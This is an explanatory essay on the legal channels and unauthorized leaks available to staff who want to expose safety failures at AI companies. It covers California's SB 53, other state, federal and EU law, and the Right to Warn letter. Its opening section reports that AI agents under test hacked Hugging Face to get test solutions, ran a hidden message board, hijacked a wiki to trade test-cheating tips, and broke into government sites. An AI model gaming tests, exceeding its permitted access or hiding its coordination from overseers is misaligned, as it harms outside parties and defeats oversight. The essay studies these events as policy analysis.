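# Legal Channels and Unauthorized Leaks for Exposing Safety Failures at AI Companies

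## What AI company staff can see, and whom they can tell

A whistleblower is someone who learns of wrongdoing or danger through work and reports it to someone who could act on it. A leak is a disclosure of confidential information without the holder's authorization. Both matter at companies that develop advanced AI because staff there see how a model behaves in training and testing long before the public can. They can report what they see to their employer, a government body, an outside evaluator, a journalist or the public, and the law treats these choices very differently. A series of incidents in 2026 at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows what staff can know that outsiders cannot.

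### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI said its own models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, with some safeguards switched off, and that they had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions.

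OpenAI's later technical report includes an internal timeline. On July 20 the company found evidence tying its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face; it went public the next day. The disclosure was quick measured from that discovery, but the company's response to earlier events is harder to defend. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on an internal software server, as well as instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. On June 27 a monitoring alert led responders to agents using such a board during a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the server had failed, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline that day and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. By July 11 the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

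OpenAI concedes in the report that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and adds that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. So some employees had seen things that their own leaders had not taken in. The public first heard about the May behavior in August, at a conference in Las Vegas (Fortune, 2026).

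Outsiders revealed the next incident, in which OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, and used it to trade tips on cheating in tests that OpenAI was running on them. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the episode from the wiki's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026); other counts range from 15,000 to 18,000. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

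In Australia, OpenAI agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, but did not reach individuals' medical records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited several weeks to notify Medicare because it wanted to give the government a full account. It later apologized for the delay. In a milder US case, OpenAI announced that its agents had read public material on two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and had accessed Census Bureau data, according to NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026). On the same day, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site.

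| Incident | When the agents acted | What OpenAI knew, and when | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Early signs from about May 26; link to the breach on July 20 | July 16, from Hugging Face; July 21, from OpenAI |
| German wiki | May and June | For weeks before publication, by unnamed employees' account | September 4, from researchers and Reuters |
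| Australian government sites | June (Medicare portal: June 18) | Mid-August; notified Medicare on September 10 | September 23, from the prime minister |
| US government sites | Summer | During a review of agent activity | September 25, from OpenAI and Transluce |

TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) gives the exact date of the Medicare intrusion, and Stanciuc's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026) dates the activity on the wiki. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent notices of "misaligned agent activity" to more than 100 organizations by September 26. However, OpenAI told NPR that a notice did not necessarily mean a security incident, and that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research on public web pages.

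Outsiders could find these incidents only because all of them left traces on someone else's computers. If the agents had never left OpenAI's own servers, outsiders would have found nothing. Even with those traces, Hugging Face could not identify the intruder it saw, and Transluce could not clearly attribute to OpenAI the activity it found on other government sites. Nobody outside could see the warnings of May and June, or who had decided that the tests could continue.

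In its defense, OpenAI said it had regarded the wiki episode as a case of misalignment, in which a system fails to follow human intentions, much like others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category well, though, so the defense has some force. Nolan notes that no law in the United States required OpenAI to disclose the incident. When a company has no duty to disclose, what outsiders learn depends largely on what its staff are willing and free to tell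 them.

### Who could receive the information

A manager or the board can act fastest. They control the systems, have the technical background, and can stop a test within minutes without revealing anything to a competitor. But they are also responsible for the schedule and the company's reputation, so a warning to them may change nothing.

Unlike a colleague, a regulator or a state attorney general can compel the company to produce documents. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in autumn 2026, and that the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. Officials can also keep reports confidential, which has drawbacks as well as benefits. Reports under the European code go to the EU's AI Office and to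 national authorities, not to the public. When journalists asked about the wiki, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when.

Legislators can question a company in public, hold hearings and change the law. What they can achieve depends heavily on whether their party has a majority, since the majority controls the committees that issue subpoenas. After the Hugging Face breach, two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. By Ryan's account, the company refused to answer. Ryan could only publicize the refusal and promise hearings if the Democrats won the House. If an insider had told them about the wiki, they could have pressed OpenAI with a specific question about it.

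Outside evaluators are independent organizations that test a company's models or safety practices by agreement with the company. They can judge whether an odd result is dangerous, which most officials and reporters cannot do without help. But the company sets the terms, and evaluators have no power to demand more time or access. OpenAI gave two evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access after the Hugging Face breach, and critics called the time and access too limited. Staff are also not free to tell evaluators whatever they like. In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

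A journalist can compare employees' accounts, ask the company to respond to the allegation, withhold the source's name and leave out harmful details. Reuters combined the employees' statements with other evidence about the wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day. But a reporter cannot order a company to stop anything, and the source gives up control over what is published.

Finally, an employee can tell everyone, by posting the information or giving it to someone who will. This reaches people whom no official would think to notify, such as the owner of a half-forgotten wiki, but it also reaches attackers. In early July, OpenAI's incident records described a newly discovered flaw in Artifactory, a commercial software product. OpenAI reported the flaw to the product's maker on July 6. An employee who had published those records in full that week might have alerted Hugging Face,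 but would also have shown every reader how to attack Artifactory's other users.

### What the law protects, and what contracts forbid

These choices differ legally in whether they count as protected disclosures, for which the law forbids an employer to punish the person who made them. Such punishment is called retaliation, and it includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and other harm inflicted because of the disclosure. Much of the difficulty lies in proving that the disclosure was the reason for the harm. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections played no part. Outsiders cannot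 tell which account is right, and an employee in her position would have to prove that she was dismissed because of her objections.

Protection also depends on the recipient. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, on the law in California, where OpenAI is based. Bullock says it protects people who tell the government, law enforcement or their own company, but not those who tell private third parties or the press. The same person can be both a "whistleblower" and a "leaker", because the first term refers to what the person reports and why it might matter to the recipient, while the second refers only to the lack of permission. The employees who spoke to Reuters were both, and on Bullock's reading they had no protection. Taking the same facts to the attorney general without OpenAI's permission would also have been a leak, but the law would have been much more likely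 to protect them.

Contracts and trade-secret law further limit what staff can disclose and to whom. A non-disclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even with facts that are already public. Trade-secret law applies even to people who have signed nothing. It protects information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. At an AI company this can include a model's design, its training methods and the layout of the computer systems behind it, and an honest account of a safety failure may have to mention any of them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 makes an exception for a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation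 of law.

That condition recurs throughout the older whistleblower statutes, and it suits AI badly. Legislators wrote many of those statutes for heavily regulated industries, often after a disaster. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, and the Dodd-Frank Act followed the 2008 financial crisis. An accountant who finds false figures can point to the rule that somebody has broken. AI developers work under far fewer rules, and a dangerous model may break none of them. In May, OpenAI's internal team saw agents leaving notes on the company's own server and reaching the internet when they should not have. That broke OpenAI's rules, but it is hard to name a statute that it broke. A warning would have come too late by mid-July, when Hugging Face had an intrusion to report to the police.

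Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law offers little protection to employees who report dangers that break no law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public even when no law is broken, but it applies only to government employees. Laws for private-sector workers generally cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only violations of law, though New York's is an exception. California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, covers dangers that break no law, but only catastrophic ones. One reason older laws require a violation is that it gives courts something definite to check, whereas experts can disagree about what is dangerous, and AI researchers disagree about this a great deal.

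### The 2024 exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

These gaps became widely known through a dispute over criticizing a company rather than revealing its secrets. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, the company's exit papers included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Kokotajlo refused to sign it, putting at risk nearly $2 million in vested (already earned) equity. The news site Vox made the terms public that May, and OpenAI backed down within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released most of those who had signed. Sayidali and colleagues credit the media coverage for this and note that the law offered little protection. A single case cannot prove that publicity works better than law.

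In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower protections were of little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

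- to make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and not to retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested equity;
- to set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may speak about risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
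- not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already met much of the first demand when it backed down on its exit papers. In response to the second, the company pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees and later published its internal policy on raising concerns, but a hotline run by the company is not a channel to an independent organization. The fourth demand was the most far-reaching, since it would excuse public breaches of confidentiality. The signatories limited it to cases in which other processes had failed, but did not say who decides whether they have.

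### Four answers to the question of who should be told

Supporters of official channels want staff to report only to the company and the government, which can act on a secret without spreading it. Supporters of conditional public disclosure would also protect an employee who goes to the press or the public if the danger is serious enough or official channels have failed. Supporters of the press would rely on journalists to select what the public needs and remove names or details that could cause specific harm. Supporters of mass publication would release archives whole or nearly whole, so that no editor or official decides what the public may see.

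People disagree about whether the legal channels work well enough for staff to rely on them alone, how much harm leaks do in practice, and whether redaction prevents that harm. They also disagree about whether the law should protect an employee who reports a danger to an outside safety organization. Such an organization may understand the danger better than a regulator would, but it has no public authority to act on it.

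## The case for reporting only to the company and the government

A warning about a dangerous model is most useful to people who can do something about the model. The company can change its plans, and the government can compel evidence and take a lawbreaking company to court, whereas a journalist or a safety organization can only publish and advise. Supporters of official channels therefore want to keep the usual confidentiality rules for every recipient except the company and the government.

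They also worry that a broader law would release trade secrets and information about dangerous capabilities. While California's SB 53 was still a bill, LawAI warned in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company take a competitor's secrets simply by hiring one of its employees. Those secrets could include model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy of it. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research, since any breakthrough would soon reach their competitors. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

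All of these harms depend on where the information goes. An employee who confidentially describes a model's weaknesses to an attorney general's office gives competitors and attackers nothing if the office keeps its files secure. Business groups doubt that governments can do so. When California planned to collect companies' risk assessments, these groups warned that hackers and foreign adversaries would try to steal the assessments.

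Confidential reports do so little damage that lawmakers can protect many kinds of them. LawAI would protect anyone who believes in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law has been broken. If companies fear for their trade secrets, lawmakers could protect only reports to a designated government office or hotline. Employees would give up the choice of whom to tell, but they could report a danger early, on incomplete evidence. That seems a reasonable exchange, because a mistaken report to officials and company lawyers takes up some of their time, while a false alarm in the press is hard to take back.

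With a designated office, employees would also know where to report. LawAI suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which then administered federal reporting rules for AI developers. LawAI's ideal law would cover contractors and outside testers as well as employees, and no contract could waive its protections. It would define broadly who may report and what they may report, but strictly limit who may receive the reports. American law also strictly limits the recipients, but it defines who may report and what they may report much more narrowly.

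### California's two statutes

Most people who build frontier models work in California, where two statutes protect them. Labor Code section 1102.5 applies to every industry. SB 53 added sections 1107 and 1107.1, which apply only to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 (SB 53) |
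|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | "Covered employees": those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | A violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk; a violation of SB 53 |
| To whom | Any government or law enforcement agency; a public body holding an inquiry; a superior; an employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The attorney general; a federal authority; a superior; another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
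| Required belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause |
| Remedies | Damages; attorney's fees; a penalty of up to $10,000, payable to the employee | Attorney's fees; temporary court orders against the employer; no list of damages |

It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. A critical safety incident can be a theft of model weights that causes death, injury or loss of property, a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It can also be a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a broad reading of "covered employee" would include anyone who works on information security, since they help prevent the theft of weights. A narrow reading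 would include only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks. The courts may have to decide which reading applies.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large. A danger to 49 people also falls outside it. An employee who sees a new kind of risk in an unreleased model can rarely estimate the death toll that precisely, so the threshold may keep people the law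 was meant to protect from reporting.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before it causes harm. Section 1107.1 protects a report that the company's activities "pose" a danger from such a risk, and a risk is something that has not happened yet. Some critics have described the law as narrower than this. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that it does not protect employees who raise a problem before it causes harm, except when they predict a catastrophe, and the outlet's comparison table lists them as unprotected without noting the exception. But the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires actual harm, determines who is a covered employee, not what that employee may report.

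For most staff, the more useful part of SB 53 may be the duties it places on companies. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A company that breaks these rules breaks state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, whatever their job and however many people are in danger. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference for staff at AI companies, gives two examples of such violations: false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and breaches of the developer's published safety policy. The rule against misleading statements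 exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The two lists of recipients differ in ways that could mislead an employee. Section 1102.5 covers a report to the Office of Emergency Services, which is a government agency, but SB 53's list for dangers that break no law does not include the office. SB 53 also does not define "federal authority." Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, doubts that the term clearly includes members of Congress, and finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. Neither section mentions the press or the public. LawAI considers it a weakness that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent, but supporters of official channels would say the list is meant to keep reports within those channels.

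### The anonymous channel inside the company

Under section 1107.1, large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously within the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. In late January 2026, LawAI knew of only one company, OpenAI, that publicly met the test for a large frontier developer, though others have probably qualified since with newer and larger models.

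The quarterly reports address a weakness of internal channels. A manager who wants to keep to a schedule can ignore a warning, but this is harder if the board will read it. If OpenAI's directors had read about the agents' message board, they might have asked why the tests were continuing, and no confidential information would have left the company. But a quarterly report could have come too late, because OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems less than seven weeks after an internal team first saw the message board.

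The law requires only a "reasonable" process and doesn't specify who should run it. LawAI warns that the company's own lawyers might do so, although their duty is to the company. The law doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to find out who made a report, and the person may be easy to guess if only a few people can use the channel. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but must have reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who sincerely reports a danger on thin evidence, and is then identified, may therefore have used the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53.

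Outside the company, covered employees can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that officials must keep the caller's identity and information confidential during the initial review, but the caller has no promise of confidentiality after that. LawAI's criticism that the external channels have no requirements of anonymity or confidentiality is therefore not quite right about the hotline.

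### Proving retaliation, and what an employee can win

California law makes retaliation easier for employees to prove. Under section 1107.1, the employee must first show, on the balance of probabilities, that a protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal or other punishment, even if it wasn't the main one. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, notes that the California Supreme Court settled in 2022 which framework applies to claims under section 1102.5. That framework shifts the burden in the same way. This shift matters in disputes such as the one over OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026, where each side gives a different reason for the dismissal. But the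 burden shifts only if the employee's report was protected.

A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case goes on. The court must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, and must consider whether refusing would discourage other employees from using their rights. An appeal by the company does not suspend the order. For someone who has just lost a salary, and perhaps a work visa, quick relief may matter more than damages several years later.

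The financial remedies are less impressive. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises companies that covered employees may sue over retaliation, and section 1107.1 lets a successful plaintiff recover attorney's fees. But Luskin notes that the section does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, which are typical of whistleblower laws, although LawAI assumes that damages are available.

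The $10,000 penalty comes from section 1102.5, not section 1107.1, although section 1107.1 lets employees combine its remedies with those of other laws. An employee who reported a violation of SB 53 can therefore invoke the penalty, but one who reported a danger that broke no law may not be able to. Either way, the penalty would hardly deter a large frontier developer, since $10,000 is at most 0.002 percent of its annual revenue. SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million for failures such as not reporting an incident or not following the published framework, but not for retaliation.

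### What lawmakers removed in September 2025

SB 53 began as a broader whistleblower bill. The March 2025 version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), protected all of a developer's employees, not just those in safety roles. The committee argued that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate AI systems without information from insiders. By September 2, the bill also covered contractors, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Three days later, an amendment limited the protection to covered employees. The Assembly committee listed the removal of contractors among several changes made to meet opponents' concerns, and noted that it would leave third parties such as auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

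Some changes went the other way. The March version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. It banned policies that stopped employees from reporting, but it didn't mention contracts. LawAI had warned that such wording would probably not cover a non-disclosure agreement that a company negotiated with one person. The final law also bans contracts that stop employees from reporting.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies had warned of the danger to their trade secrets. Gandhi said that if too many people had the protections, more might use them unfairly against their employers. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed any protection for reports of dangers that break no law. They argued that existing law set a clear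 standard by protecting people who reported illegal acts, whereas researchers may reasonably disagree about which experiments are risky.

The letter's concern about clarity is reasonable, but legislators have accepted the same uncertainty in other laws. The federal standard for government employees is decades old, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads protect both contractors and employees, and cover safety hazards even when no law has been broken.

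Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for leaving out contractors and evaluators, because they already know the secrets and the bill would have protected them only when they reported to the company or the government. Leaving them out reduced companies' exposure to lawsuits from people who worked with them. Ganz and Koch point out in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a non-disclosure agreement can now forbid an evaluator to take an ignored warning to the company's board or a regulator, even though supporters of official channels recommend reporting to both.

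### New York and Illinois

New York restricts who can receive a protected report, but it doesn't require the danger to be catastrophic. Its Labor Law section 740 protects workers who tell a supervisor or a public body about something they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Contractors can qualify, and LawAI notes that a serious danger to one person is enough. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as an imminent and serious danger to the public. This gives the company the first chance to fix the problem, as many supporters of official channels would want.

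New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed had its own whistleblower protections for employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation. The San Francisco Public Press reports that after negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the state decided to rely on its existing whistleblower protections instead. For someone reporting a danger that breaks no law, those protections are stronger than SB 53's.

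Illinois has a general whistleblower statute with a similar standard. It protects any employee in the state who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. AI staff there can rely on it regardless of what the state's frontier AI law, SB 315, provides. But neither state's law gives much protection to staff employed in California.

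### Securities law and trade secrets

Employees anywhere in the country can report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but only about possible violations of securities law. If a company tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities and then skips the tests, it may have misled them. The SEC has no obvious reason to get involved if the company never promised to test, even though the danger may be just as great.

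The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding reports to the agency about possible securities violations, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. In 2024 lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke this rule because they made no exception for such reports. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards.

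Protection from retaliation is patchier. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) recounts how officials at first read the law so narrowly that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covers employees of a public company's contractors. It still does not cover employees of a privately held AI developer that is neither a subsidiary nor a contractor of a public company. The Dodd-Frank Act applies whether or not the employer's shares are publicly traded, but in 2018 the Supreme Court held that its ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC.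 An employee who raises the problem inside the company first could be dismissed before qualifying for that protection.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees immunity from civil and criminal liability when they report a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or a lawyer. The employee does not have to be right about the violation, and can get a lawyer's advice before deciding whether to tell an official.

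This immunity does not fully match California's protections. Section 1102.5 does not stop employers from acting against employees who breach trade-secret confidentiality, so those employees must rely on the federal immunity. Section 1107.1 has no such exception and covers some dangers that break no law, but the federal immunity does not extend to them. A covered employee who reveals part of a model's design to explain a lawful catastrophic danger might therefore face a trade-secret claim. A court might treat the claim itself as retaliation, but few employees would want to take that risk. They would be safer if they could also point to a suspected violation of SB 53, such as a misleading statement about the same danger.

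### The bills in Congress

Congress could close several of these gaps. On May 15, 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S.1792. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide, at AI developers of any size. It would protect them when they report any federal violation connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security lapses that might let someone steal state-of-the-art AI.

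The bill would protect reports to supervisors, colleagues with authority to act, regulators, law enforcement and any member or committee of Congress. This would remove the doubt SB 53 leaves about whether reports to Congress are protected, but reports to the press would remain unprotected. A person who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest and compensatory damages, and no employment contract or arbitration agreement could waive them. However, courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested equity, which can make up much of their pay at an AI company.

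Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They fear that an employee would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that the company could cite any response at all as a defense. The bill partly addresses this by protecting a person who "reasonably believes" the conduct is a violation, even if they turn out to be wrong. But the employee would still need a reasonable belief about the company's response, which someone outside management may know little about.

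The bill has two other gaps that matter for AI. The only legal violations it covers are those of federal law, so a breach of SB 53 would not count unless it also involved a danger the bill describes. The bill also probably excludes researchers at independent evaluation organizations, because they don't work for the developer whose model they test.

S.1792 went to the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and was still there in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment would extend protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered independent contractors. The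 defense bill was still unfinished in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* compared a version that the full House had passed with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee.

A broader bipartisan proposal, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections, but it was still a draft in August. Until one of these measures passes, most AI staff depend on state law. But in December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations.

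### When no official has the power to act

The case for official channels assumes that officials can act on a report, which may be untrue for dangers that break no law. LawAI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. An employee may therefore tell the right person and see nothing happen. The public is unlikely to find out, because reports by covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows. The attorney general will publish a yearly summary from January 2027, but it will be anonymized and aggregated, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

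Officials may also fail to understand what they receive. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, an insider-support organization that Koch founded. Every respondent was not very confident or not confident at all that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people responded, so the result is weak evidence about lab staff in general. Still, people who expect officials to ignore them have little reason to risk their jobs by reporting.

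Supporters of official channels can reply that information is useful even to officials who cannot yet order a company to act. LawAI describes whistleblower laws as essentially a way for government to gather information. A report of a danger that breaks no law may lead investigators to a misleading statement or a broken safety commitment by the company, either of which the attorney general can punish. Officials can also share reports with others in government, including legislators, who can change the law.

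Ganz and Koch argue that SB 53 will force California to acquire AI expertise, and report that the attorney general's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert. In September 2025 the state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight more staff and about $2 million a year to carry out its duties under the bill, which at that point also included receiving companies' incident reports. That is a small team to keep up with the largest AI developers, but unlike a newspaper or a safety organization, it would have the power to compel companies to act.

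This reply is convincing for dangers that develop over months, because officials have time to investigate and legislators to act. It is much weaker when a company plans to release a dangerous but lawful model within days. The attorney general can then ask the company to wait, but may have no legal power to make it wait.

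## The case for allowing public disclosure under conditions

An employee who expects a dangerous but lawful release within days gains little by telling an official who cannot stop it. Supporters of conditional public disclosure would let that employee go to the press or the public without losing legal protection. They agree that the company or the authorities should usually hear first, but an authority may be slow, lack the power to act, or be too close to the company it oversees. They want the law to set tests in advance, such as a missed deadline or an imminent danger, and to protect anyone who meets them.

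Such a law would also put pressure on the official channels. A company risks little by ignoring a warning if the employee can't take it elsewhere, but it has a reason to answer if the employee is allowed to go public in three months. Publicity can also change a company's behavior without an order from a regulator, as when OpenAI gave up its lifelong non-disparagement agreements within days of Vox's report.

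European law has accepted much of this argument. American law has mostly rejected it for private companies, although it protects some government employees who talk to reporters.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU Whistleblower Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, 2019) sets minimum standards that every member state must write into its own law. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. A breach can be an unlawful act or one that defeats the purpose of the rules. Whistleblowers need only reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they can report a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will. Contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, job applicants and former employees qualify, so the Directive probably covers an outside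 tester of an AI model, whom California's SB 53 leaves out.

The ordinary route to a protected public disclosure runs as follows:

1. The employee reports to the company or directly to a public authority. Governments must encourage people to try the company first if it can deal with the problem and the employee sees no risk of retaliation, but the choice is the employee's. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel.
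2. The company or authority acknowledges the report within seven days.
3. The company has three months from that acknowledgment to tell the employee what it has done or plans to do, and why. An authority also has three months, or six in justified cases.
4. If an authority has received the report and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline, the employee may go public.

Under Article 15, an employee whose company does not respond to an internal report must still report to an authority and wait again before going public, unless an exception applies. The two waits could total more than six months, or more than nine in a complicated case.

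There are two exceptions. An employee can go public immediately with reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because the damage could be irreversible. An employee can also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company. Article 15 also does not affect national systems that already protect people who go directly to the press, such as Sweden's.

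The OpenAI incidents show how much depends on the exceptions. Suppose the Directive had covered OpenAI's staff and an employee had told an authority about the agents' message board on May 26, 2026. The deadline would have passed in late August at the earliest, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. To go public before then, the employee would have needed the exception for imminent danger, and a message board on an internal server hardly looked like an emergency in May. The argument for imminent danger would have been stronger on July 7, when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after discovering the takeover of its server.

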